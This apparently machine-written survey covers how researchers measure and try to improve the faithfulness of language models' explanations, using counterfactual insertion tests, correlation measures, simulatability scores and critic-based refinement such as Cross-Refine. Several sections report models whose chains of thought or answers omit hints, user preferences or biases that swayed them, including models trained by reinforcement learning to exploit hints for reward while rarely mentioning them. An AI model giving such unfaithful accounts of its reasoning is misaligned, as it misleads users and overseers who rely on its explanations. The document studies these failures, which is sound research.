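# Iterative refinement of natural-language explanations and its effect on faithfulness

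## What is a faithful explanation of a model's decision?

A natural-language explanation states why a language model gave a certain answer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write such explanations fluently on request. Researchers try to improve them through iterative refinement, in which a critic assesses a draft, the model revises it, and the cycle repeats. Some methods also train the model on the critic's verdicts. The refined explanation may describe more accurately why the model decided as it did, or it may only read better. Determining which happens requires experiments, and the answer depends on how one defines a faithful explanation.

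In *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In one example, the first sentence is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the second is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The right answer is "contradiction", and a human annotator explained, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

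An explanation that a model writes after its answer is called a post-hoc explanation, and it comes too late to have influenced that answer. Reasoning that the model writes out before its answer is called a chain of thought, and "reasoning models" are models trained to write long ones. A chain of thought could have influenced the answer, but coming first does not prove that it did. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for a chain of thought whose steps only rationalize an answer that was already settled. "Post-hoc" can therefore describe either text written after the answer or reasoning written before the answer but after the model had settled on it.

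### Faithfulness, plausibility and fluency

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the definitions that later work keeps citing. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper also lists readability as a separate quality, which is close to fluency, meaning how clear, coherent and well written a text is. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) counts an explanation as plausible if it convinces readers of the model's prediction, even if the prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful.

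The stick example shows how the three can differ. In the dataset it comes from, some words appear mostly with one label, as "nobody" and "sleeping" do with contradictions. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network that never saw the first sentence of each pair still picked the right label 67% of the time. A model could similarly learn to associate "empty-handed" with contradiction and answer "contradiction" without using the stick at all.

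The annotator's sentence is plausible, but it is clumsily worded and unfaithful to this model, because the stick played no part in the decision. "People who dress in black seldom walk away from anything" is fluent but neither plausible nor faithful. "Word empty-handed, mostly contradiction, other sentence not use" is faithful, but it is in broken English and hardly anyone would accept it as a reason. A polished version of the annotator's sentence is more troublesome, because it would be plausible and fluent but still unfaithful. An editor who saw only the two sentences, the answer and the explanation would have no reason to object to it.

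Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility, as do comparisons with human-written reference explanations. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that faithfulness should be assessed by degree, for particular models and inputs, rather than as a yes-or-no property, because any explanation approximates the process it describes and loses information.

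Plausibility and faithfulness can still be correlated. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared plausibility scores from GPT-4o with a measure of faithfulness across several explaining models and found a positive correlation. The paper cautions that its sample was small. The correlation is also across models, where larger ones tend to do better on both measures, so it doesn't show what happens to faithfulness when one model refines one explanation.

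### Disclosure and dependence

Researchers use "faithfulness" for two properties. The first is disclosure, which means that the explanation states what influenced the answer. The second is dependence, which means that the answer causally depends on the explanation, so a different explanation would have led to a different answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) calls disclosure "explanatory faithfulness" and dependence "causal faithfulness".

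Their illustration of disclosure is a question about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model picks "to be helpful". Insert the word "secretly", and suppose that the model now picks "to take credit". A faithful explanation of the new answer mentions the secrecy. An explanation that still describes a generous colleague does not disclose what changed the answer. (Changing the input in this way is one of the main tests of faithfulness.)

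Testing whether a model's answer depends on its explanation requires changing the explanation. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's chains of thought short after each sentence and had the model answer at that point. If the answer already matched the one given with the full chain, the remaining sentences hadn't changed it. The chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. When the researchers planted a mistake in the chain and let the model continue from there, ranking the tasks by how often the answer changed gave nearly the same order. The model is old now, but the result is still a warning that the same model's answers can depend on its written reasoning in one task but only a little in another.

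Whether an explanation influences the answer is a separate matter from whether it names the answer's real cause. A post-hoc explanation has no influence on the answer but may still name the right cause. A chain of thought may completely determine the answer yet omit something that swayed it, such as a remark by the user. Camburu and colleagues built a system of this second type, in which one network wrote an explanation and another chose the label from that explanation alone, so the label had to depend on the explanation. Accuracy was just under 82%, compared with about 84% for a network that labelled first and explained afterwards. The share of explanations that the researchers judged correct rose from about 35% to 50%, and to 64% when they added an attention mechanism. The researchers were judging whether the reasons were good, so these results don't show why the first network wrote the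 explanations it did.

The labels are unreliable. Cheah and colleagues at one point list the truncation study under explanatory faithfulness, although it tests dependence. It is safer to classify a test by what it changes and what it then checks.

### How often models omit what swayed them

Much of the evidence on disclosure comes from experiments that plant cues, pieces of text that push a model toward a particular answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that the models' answers shifted but their chains of thought did not mention the features.

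In 2025 Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hints into multiple-choice questions for reasoning models and examined the cases where the hint had changed the answer. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a long chain of thought is not evidence of faithfulness. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often for reward, the models mentioned the hints in under 2% of cases.

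Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the answers that the hint had changed. It mentioned hints about unauthorized access to the answer key in 79.4% of cases, but claims that the model had given the same answer before in only 35.5%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The percentages also depend heavily on the judge, so they are not fixed properties of a model. For hints that cite a professor's opinion, one automatic judge found acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases and another in 97.3%.

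In the same study, a keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. The prompts asked only for an answer, not for what influenced it, and keyword matching is crude, so the gap is weak evidence of concealment. But it shows that the final answer, which is what users normally read, can leave out information that the model wrote in its reasoning.

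A newer measurement sets a stricter standard. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, on cues about a user's preferences, for instance liberal or conservative politics. They did not ask whether the chain of thought mentions the preference. They asked whether it records a decision to tailor the answer to it. If CFR is the share of cued answers that follow the preference, and VCR the share of those whose chain of thought records the decision, then the share of answers that follow the preference without any such record is

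UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR).

If half of the answers follow the cue and 60% of those record the decision, UAR is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. On every model, VCR was lower when the cue came through a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. This gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.77 across models. VCR was also lower when the model had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary stated it. A second judge found the same patterns but gave every model a higher VCR. The study covers no closed models, so it doesn't show how the leading commercial systems of 2026 would score.

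Planted cues are artificial and may create the problem they detect. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead asked models pairs of opposite questions without planted cues. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a certain salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no, with an argument about hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it mostly answered no again, arguing that "south of" means little for places so far apart. Each argument looks passable alone, but no single rule could produce both. Across 4,834 pairs, the rate of such systematic contradictions ran from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13% for GPT-4o-mini. These rates are much lower than those for planted cues, but the two are not directly comparable, because these are shares of all question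 pairs, while Young counts only answers that a hint had already changed. The contradictions might also arise because rewording a question leads the model to recall different facts, an explanation that Arcuschin and colleagues think less likely but do not rule out.

### Revising a text and training a model

In refinement methods, a generator drafts an explanation and a critic returns comments or a score. The critic may be the same model, another model, a logic program or a simulator that tries to predict the model's answers. The generator then revises the explanation, and the loop repeats until the critic accepts it or a fixed number of rounds is reached. In the stick example, a first draft might read "The two sentences contradict each other". The critic comments that this only restates the answer, and the generator changes it to "Someone who is holding a stick is not empty-handed". The revision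 is more useful to a reader, but it is less faithful than the draft if the model answered because of the word "empty-handed".

Such a loop changes the text but not the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that its behaviour depends on. The next question therefore starts from the same model. Training does change the weights, and therefore every later first draft. It may also change the decisions that the model is supposed to explain. Cheah and colleagues point out that faithfulness has no fixed answer key, because what counts as a faithful explanation depends on the decisions of one particular model and may change during training.

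Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make examples of the desired output more probable. If the examples are human-written explanations, the model learns to write what people would write. Jacovi and Goldberg use this kind of training as their example of how explanations can be plausible without any guarantee that they are faithful.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, so it doesn't need example text to copy. A scoring function gives each output a reward, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The function can be a trained network, called a reward model, or a rule that a program checks. The model learns whatever raises the score, including tricks the designers did not foresee.

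Several of the training experiments use a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of outputs for the same prompt, and the method compares each reward with the others in the group:

advantage of output i = (reward of i − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose four explanations of one answer receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the good explanations get an advantage of +1 and the bad ones −1, and the update moves the model toward the good ones. If all four receive the same reward, the rewards don't push the model in any direction. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy. The older method PPO trains an additional network to estimate how well an output should do. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory, as *Reinforcement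 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

### The recurring datasets

Four datasets come up often. e-SNLI, the source of the stick example, adds human explanations to a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. Camburu and colleagues had annotators highlight the words that mattered and then write an explanation using them. The explanations reveal a lot about the label, because a network given only the explanation predicted the label correctly 96.83% of the time.

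ECQA does something similar for multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, with explanations of why one option is right and the others are wrong. *SemEval-2020 Task 4* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2020) describes ComVE, which has 11,997 items built around pairs of near-identical statements. In one pair, "John put a turkey into a fridge" makes sense and "John put an elephant into the fridge" does not. A system has to identify the nonsensical statement, choose the reason it makes no sense from three options, or write the reason itself.

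*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level. MMLU includes answers but not explanations. It is useful for studying faithfulness because researchers can easily add a cue to a question and see whether the model chooses a different letter.

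## How can one tell whether an explanation has become more faithful?

Nobody can look up a model's true reasons, so researchers change the input, as with the word "secretly" in the question about Jordan, and check whether the explanation reflects what changed the answer. The main measures all build on this idea but differ in how they treat changes that had no influence, which determines whether a wordier explanation gets a better score.

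### The counterfactual test

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simplest version. The tester inserts a word or short phrase into an input, has the model answer and explain again, and discards the cases where the answer stays the same. When the answer changes, the new explanation counts as unfaithful unless it mentions the insertion.

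One input describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, followed by the statement "A tall person in a suit". The model's output was that the description neither supports nor contradicts the statement, with the explanation "Not all men are tall." Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the answer to "contradiction" and the explanation to "A man is not a tall person." The new explanation is still about height and doesn't mention the colour, even though adding the colour changed the answer.

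The score is a simple proportion:

unfaithfulness = changed answers whose explanation omits the insertion / all changed answers.

On CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, one of the tested systems changed its answer on 67% of the items after at least one insertion, and in 88% of those cases the explanation didn't mention the inserted text. The test thus found an unfaithful explanation on 59% of all items. The systems were small T5 models trained on human-written explanations, so the percentages are now of historical interest, but researchers still use the method.

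The score depends on which examples the denominator includes. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses a variant that divides by all examples and subtracts the result from 1, so that higher is better. If 14 of 1,000 insertions change the answer and the explanations mention none of those 14, this variant gives 0.986, which looks nearly perfect. The paper acknowledges this problem and also reports how often explanations mention the insertion when the answer changes.

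Atanasova and colleagues caution that the test covers only the inserted reason, so an explanation can pass it and still misstate everything else. The insertion may also affect the model's output indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the input. They guess that this is rare and argue that the explanation should mention the insertion anyway. Automatic scoring checks for the exact inserted word and would miss a paraphrase, although they found no paraphrases when they read 800 explanations.

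Their second test starts from the explanation. On ComVE, they replaced the sensible sentence of each pair with the model's explanation and checked whether the model still picked the other sentence as nonsensical. Up to 40% of explanations failed. (FaithLM's contrary-hint score, which belongs to a later section, works in a related way, by giving the model a hint that contradicts its explanation.)

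### The loophole of mentioning everything

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model can get a perfect score on the insertion test by repeating its whole input as its explanation. The explanation then always contains the inserted word, even though it doesn't show why the model gave its answer.

Suppose a tester makes 100 one-word insertions, 50 of which change the model's answer. A copier repeats the input every time, so it mentions all 50 influential words and scores 0% unfaithful. A selective explainer mentions 30 of the influential words and 5 of the others. It omits 20 of the 50 influential words, so it scores 40% unfaithful. Yet the copier's explanations don't show a reader which words mattered, whereas 30 of the 35 words the selective explainer mentions changed the answer.

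The remedy that Siegel and colleagues propose is to keep all 100 cases and correlate influence with mention. If both are yes-or-no, the correlation is the phi coefficient:

phi = (influential mentioned × others omitted − influential omitted × others mentioned) / √(influential × others × all mentioned × all omitted).

For the selective explainer this is (30 × 45 − 20 × 5) / √(50 × 50 × 35 × 65), or about 0.52. For the copier it is 0/0, because its mentions never vary. That is undefined, but Cheah and colleagues count it as zero, as they do for a model that never mentions an insertion. In both cases, what the explanation mentions is unrelated to what mattered.

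The 2024 paper measures influence by degree. A yes-or-no count treats a shift from 49% to 51% in the probability of an answer as influential if it tips the balance, but ignores a shift from 1% to 49%. The Correlational Counterfactual Test, or CCT, instead uses the total variation distance between the model's answer probabilities before and after the insertion:

TVD = ½ × sum over all answers of |probability before − probability after|,

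CCT = correlation between TVD and mention.

One input describes four horses pulling a carriage, and the model has to decide whether the horses are scrawny. When the researchers added the word "joyous" to describe the horses, the probability that Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, assigned to "contradiction" rose from about 24% to 94%. The probability of "neutral" fell from 75% to 5%, giving a TVD of 0.70. The model explained, "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." The reasoning is odd, but the explanation names a word that had a large influence on the prediction.

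The two scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. When Llama 2 70B answered before explaining, its explanations scored as more faithful on ECQA than on e-SNLI in the counterfactual test (24.1% unfaithful against 29.3%), but less faithful by CCT (0.083 against 0.411). Siegel and colleagues found that the ECQA explanations mention most insertions, whether or not the insertions affected the answer. They suggest that this is because the explanations are long and repeat much of the question.

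Because many commercial models do not reveal their answer probabilities, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, returned to yes-or-no influence and called the resulting phi coefficient Phi-CCT. Across their experiments on 75 models, Phi-CCT explained 92% of the variance in CCT, while the original counterfactual test explained 9%. They also proved that a model whose mentions are statistically independent of influence can get a perfect score on the counterfactual test, but no more than zero on CCT or Phi-CCT.

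### When short explanations have the advantage

Correlation has a bias of its own, and it can favour brevity. Random insertions seldom change an answer. On ComVE, only 1.4% of them changed the choice of Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When influential words are that rare, an explainer has many more chances to mention a word needlessly than to omit one that mattered. Siegel and colleagues express this as

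phi = √k × (TPR − FPR) / √[(k × TPR + FPR) × (k × (1 − TPR) + 1 − FPR)],

where TPR is the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention, FPR is the share of the others that they mention, and k is the number of influential insertions divided by the number of others.

We can add a terse explainer to the worked example, which mentions 20 of the 50 influential words and only 1 of the others. In the last column of the table, each explainer mentions influential words and other words at the same rates as before, but influential words are as rare as they were on ComVE.

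| Explainer | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Counterfactual test | Phi, half influential | Phi, 1.4% influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0% unfaithful | undefined, counted as 0 | undefined, counted as 0 |
| Selective | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 40% unfaithful | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Terse | 20 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 60% unfaithful | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The terse explainer overtakes the selective one, although neither has changed. Similarly, Qwen 2.5 72B scored higher on CCT and Phi-CCT when prompted for concise explanations than when prompted for comprehensive ones.

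To get around this, Siegel and colleagues ask a model for explanations of several lengths, plot TPR against FPR for each, and take the area under the resulting curve. They call this F-AUROC. It runs from 0.5 for explanations that carry no information to 1, and it does not depend on how rare influential words are. If the selective and terse explainers were one model under two length instructions, its F-AUROC would be about 0.76 in either column. (Monitor G-mean, a score from the later training experiments, likewise combines two such rates.)

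Larger models within a family scored higher on F-AUROC. Siegel and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because on commonsense questions the reason people find plausible is often the one an accurate model uses. Still, even a large model's answer can depend on details that no reader would suspect. Qwen 2.5 72B assigned a 99.8% probability to a description leaving open whether an older man was outdoors. After the researchers called a building in the description "greyish", the model assigned a 93.8% probability to his being outdoors, and its explanation did not mention the word.

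For refinement, the more serious problem is that an explanation can pass the test by mentioning everything. A critic that asks for more detail tends to get a longer explanation, which is more likely to contain the inserted word. The unfaithfulness rate can then fall even though the model is no better at identifying what influenced its answer. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), whose method works in this setting, uses the counterfactual test with 20 insertions per input and treats a lower rate as greater faithfulness. To interpret such a drop, one also needs to know how often the revised explanations mention words that made no difference.

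Cheah and colleagues add two checks for ways of raising a score without making explanations more faithful. They compare the lengths of explanations that do and don't mention the insertion, and they calculate an overlap ratio, the number of distinct words shared with the prompt divided by the length of the explanation. High overlap where the model correctly mentions an influential word would suggest copying. Even with these checks, a model might learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, since the testers insert nothing else, a possibility Siegel and colleagues themselves raise. All of these tests also match words rather than arguments, so an illogical explanation passes if it contains the right word.

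### From words to concepts

People rarely explain a decision by citing a single word. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) instead test the influence of concepts, such as a job applicant's age or gender. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Across 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

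Their measure, causal concept faithfulness, gives each concept two numbers. The causal effect (CE) is how far the model's answers shift when the concept changes. The explanation-implied effect (EE) is how often the explanations credit the concept:

CE = average, over alternative values, of the KL divergence between the answer probabilities after and before the change,

EE = share of explanations, for the original and the altered questions, that credit the concept,

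faithfulness = correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in a question.

KL divergence also measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A second language model, GPT-4o in these experiments, lists the concepts, writes the altered questions and judges which concepts an explanation credits with influencing the answer. Because a question may contain only a few concepts, the researchers use a statistical model that pools information from similar concepts and questions.

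In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. One checks the oven, the other asks for help with measurements, and the model must say who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that it could not tell, saying that the actions were ambiguous. Its explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had a CE of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had a CE of 0.64. Its score on the question was −0.34. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, the model often chose the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model avoid judgements when a question mentions social identity, and that its explanations hide this.

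Over 30 such questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 and the more advanced GPT-4o scored 0.56, with wide and overlapping uncertainty intervals. GPT-3.5's explanations more often left out the influence of a social bias, while GPT-4o's more often left out the influence of its caution. Matton and colleagues note that GPT-3.5's omissions may therefore be more harmful, despite its higher score. On medical exam questions, three models scored between 0.30 and 0.50. In one case, a patient's mental state on arrival affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer more than any other concept, but its explanations never cited it as an influence.

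The method penalizes incompleteness and unsoundness, terms used by Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. An incomplete explanation leaves out something that influenced the model's output, and an unsound one cites something that didn't. The copier does so well on the counterfactual test because the test checks only for incompleteness.

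### Predicting the model's other answers

An explanation can also be judged by what a reader can do with it. If a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", one would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. A language model writes related questions, a human or another model infers from the explanation how the explained model will answer them, and the researchers compare these predictions with the real answers:

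precision = correct predictions / questions for which the explanation implies an answer,

generality = 1 − average similarity between those questions.

For example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork. It then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it would lead a reader to expect a different answer about pork belly.

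Using new questions also limits label leakage, where an explanation helps a reader guess an answer by restating it. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when they came before the answer and 84% when they came after. To check that the measure could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made models argue for the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

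Precision alone does not show how much the explanation helped, since a reader who knows about birds might predict the penguin answer without it. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) raises this objection to simulatability tests in general. To address it, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has people and language models make predictions both without and with the explanation.

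Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the same comparison into a score, normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, NSG is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%, which means the explanation removed a third of the predictor's errors. A negative score means explanations mislead the predictor on average.

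They tested 18 models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, on yes-or-no decisions about patients, employees, bank customers and moral dilemmas. The related questions came from the same datasets and differed from the original in at most two features, which avoids strange sentences with random adverbs. Five models, at least three of them among the 18, made the predictions and were always given the answer to the original question. Every model's explanations improved prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with NSG between 11% and 36.5%.

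Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 kept the car on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal, but it chose to swerve when the genders were reversed.

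Models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs, which limits NSG however good the explanations are. For Qwen3-32B, even a perfect predictor would have reached only 77.8%. The measured NSG was 35.6%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%. NSG also depends heavily on the questions a tester picks, ranging from 6% on moral dilemmas to about 43% on diabetes.

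It is less clear that a high NSG means that a model has reported its own reasons. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in every family, but not by much. For the Claude 4.5 models, NSG was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with someone else's. The largest gap, for GPT-5, was 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, and it may well be. But most of the gain is available to an outsider who can guess how models tend to decide such cases. If a refinement method raises NSG, the critic may simply have supplied a better outside guess. (The guess could still be correct, of course, and then the explanation would describe the model accurately even though the model had no special insight.)

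### Human reference texts and ratings

Some evaluations do not run the explained model on a second input. Similarity metrics such as METEOR and BERTScore compare an explanation with a human-written one for the same question. For ratings of "perceived faithfulness", readers judge how well an explanation seems to match the model's reasoning. Neither method examines the model's actual reasons, so both measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

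*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) describes a sanity check for measures of faithfulness. The researchers deliberately produced bad explanations by showing the network that writes them only one of the two sentences, or only the label. A measure of faithfulness should give these explanations lower scores. The researchers also tested METEOR and BERTScore, which measure how similar an explanation is to a human-written one. Such metrics might pass, since an explanation written from partial information will often differ from the human one. They could still give a high score to an explanation that closely resembles the human one but misdescribes the model's reasoning.

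The most relevant evidence on ratings comes from Chen and colleagues, who had people rate the plausibility of four explanations of the same input and compared the ratings with simulation precision. The correlation was almost zero (0.012), while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.388. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* reports a positive correlation, but between models. That is less relevant here, because a critic that prefers one draft to another is doing something closer to choosing among explanations of one input. The evidence from Chen and colleagues is indirect, since their raters judged factual correctness and coherence rather than perceived faithfulness, but raters can judge either quality only from the text.

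### When the measures disagree

Luo and colleagues applied three measures to Qwen3.5-9B on multiple-choice questions with a planted hint: hint verbalization (roughly the share of hint-driven answers whose explanation names the hint), causal concept faithfulness, and NSG. When they added an instruction to ignore the user's opinion, hint verbalization fell from 0.225 to 0.019, while causal concept faithfulness rose from 0.274 to 0.475 and NSG rose from −0.083 to −0.025. The fall in verbalization is clear, but for the other two measures the uncertainty intervals with and without the instruction overlap.

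The instruction may have weakened the hint's influence, leaving less to disclose, but also made the model less likely to mention the influence that remained. Reporting only one of the three scores could make the instruction look either harmful or mildly helpful, depending on which one was chosen.

Luo and colleagues' method deletes from the question whatever the model's first explanation did not credit, then asks the model again. Causal concept faithfulness rose to 0.873. Hint verbalization rose to 1, which the procedure guarantees, but NSG was still only 0.211. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method works by changing the answer to fit the explanation. A before-and-after comparison should therefore also report whether the answers changed. Otherwise, a higher score could mean that the model now decides differently, rather than that it describes its original decision better.

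### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank raise a more basic objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023). They argue that tests such as the counterfactual test measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether its explanations are faithful, because the tester never sees the computation that produced them. They compare a test that could examine a model's inner workings to a lie detector, which uses cues that are hard to suppress. Their alternative, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then checks whether the two patterns match. It assumes that they should match if the explanation is faithful, which is debatable because producing an answer and explaining it are different tasks.

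Siegel and colleagues reply that an intervention does reveal something about the model's reasoning. If inserting "blue" changes the answer, then the answer depends on that word in that context, and one can check whether the explanation reflects that. They add that looking inside a model is not automatically more reliable. Contrast-Consistent Search, a method from 2022, was designed to use a model's internal activations to detect whether the model "knew" a statement was true. Later researchers found that it often detected features unrelated to knowledge.

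Parcalabescu and Frank treat CCT more favourably than other tests because it uses the model's probabilities as well as its text. The 2025 results weaken that distinction, since Phi-CCT ignores probabilities and still gives nearly the same results. Most of what CCT detects is therefore visible in the answers alone. The explanation swaps by Mayne and colleagues are also relevant to the objection. If a model's own explanation predicts its behaviour better than one from a stronger model that gave the same answer, it probably contains some information from inside the model, though the small differences suggest not much.

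The objection is strongest against a passing score. Suppose the explanation in the suit example had been "The suit is blue, not black." It would have passed the counterfactual test whether the model had noticed the conflict between the colours or had merely learned that colour words often go with contradictions. In the second case, the stated reason would be false. A failure is harder to dismiss. In the original example, "blue" changed the answer and the explanation left it out, which is an omission however the network arrived at its answer.

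## What does criticism from a second model or a logic checker improve?

The model that wrote the draft is the easiest critic to set up. In Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), a model writes an answer, comments on it, revises it using the comments, and repeats the cycle. Wang, Anikina and colleagues (2025) report in *Cross-Refine* that this worked only with large, powerful models. Smaller ones tended to repeat their first draft or make things up.

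Wang and colleagues cite two results from 2024 that suggest a reason. Huang and colleagues found that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning. Tyen and colleagues found that models struggle to spot reasoning errors but can fix them when told where they are. The models in these studies are old now, but the second result explains why researchers turned to outside critics, which can look for the errors that the generator struggles to find.

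### How Cross-Refine works

Cross-Refine assigns the roles of generator (G) and critic (C) to two language models and goes through five steps:

1. The generator answers the question and writes a first explanation: draft = G(question).
2. The critic decides whether the draft needs improvement: verdict = C(question, draft).
3. The critic comments on the draft: feedback = C(question, draft).
4. The critic writes an explanation of its own: suggestion = C(question, draft, feedback).
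5. The generator writes the final version: revision = G(question, draft, feedback, suggestion).

One ECQA question is why a person would put flowers in a room with dirty gym socks. The generator's draft explanation was that the flowers make the room prettier with their colours and pleasant fragrance. The feedback was that the draft neglected the connection between the flowers and the socks, and that fragrance probably mattered more than looks. The critic's suggested explanation was that flowers counteract the odour, and the final version was that they mask it. The generator has to work out its own repair from the feedback, but it can copy the suggestion because that is a finished text.

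Both models do their "learning in tandem", as the paper's subtitle calls it, from examples in their prompts, without updating their weights. The examples come from a set of 60 that the researchers assembled. Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, wrote the first explanations for that set, ChatGPT supplied the feedback and suggestions, and the researchers reviewed the results. (A later section covers systems that train their critics.) Cross-Refine revises each explanation only once, so it is less iterative than Self-Refine.

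### What the automatic scores show

Wang and colleagues tested three open-weight models, Qwen2-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B, in every combination of roles. The questions came from e-SNLI, ECQA and HealthFC, which contains health claims with medical documents and verdicts. They scored the explanations with three metrics, on which higher is better. BLEURT measures similarity to a human-written explanation, and BARTScore measures how well the generated and human-written explanations predict each other. TIGERScore uses a trained language model to list mistakes and deducts between 0.5 and 5 points for each. Like METEOR and BERTScore, these metrics measure plausibility and writing quality, not faithfulness.

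On these measures, Cross-Refine usually beats Self-Refine. On ECQA, every Cross-Refine combination of models got a better TIGERScore than Self-Refine did with the same generator. The advantage does not require a second model, since Cross-Refine still did better on 25 of 27 scores (three models, three datasets and three metrics) when one model played both roles. In that case, the main difference from Self-Refine is that the model writes a separate suggestion before revising. The results do not include scores for the first drafts, so they show which method produced the better final text but not how much either method improved it.

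Pairing different models often backfired on medical claims. These are the TIGERScores on HealthFC:

| Generator | Self-Refine | Qwen2 as critic | Mixtral as critic | Llama3 as critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | −1.09 | −0.79 | −2.67 | −2.65 |
| Mixtral | −2.28 | −1.11 | −1.41 | −0.63 |
| Llama3 | −1.85 | −2.87 | −2.87 | −0.97 |

Four of the six mixed pairs did worse than Self-Refine, and they did so on the other two metrics as well. Wang and colleagues state that mixed pairs in general underperform on this dataset, but the two with Mixtral as generator did better than Self-Refine, and one of them got the best score in the table. (The table follows the column headings in the paper's main results. The paper lists the generator first elsewhere, and if the headings are the wrong way round, five of the six pairs lose.)

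Wang and colleagues suspect that general-purpose models have too little medical knowledge to give useful advice, and that wrong advice can make an explanation worse. That may be part of the reason, but the same models, with the same medical knowledge, improved on Self-Refine when they criticized their own drafts.

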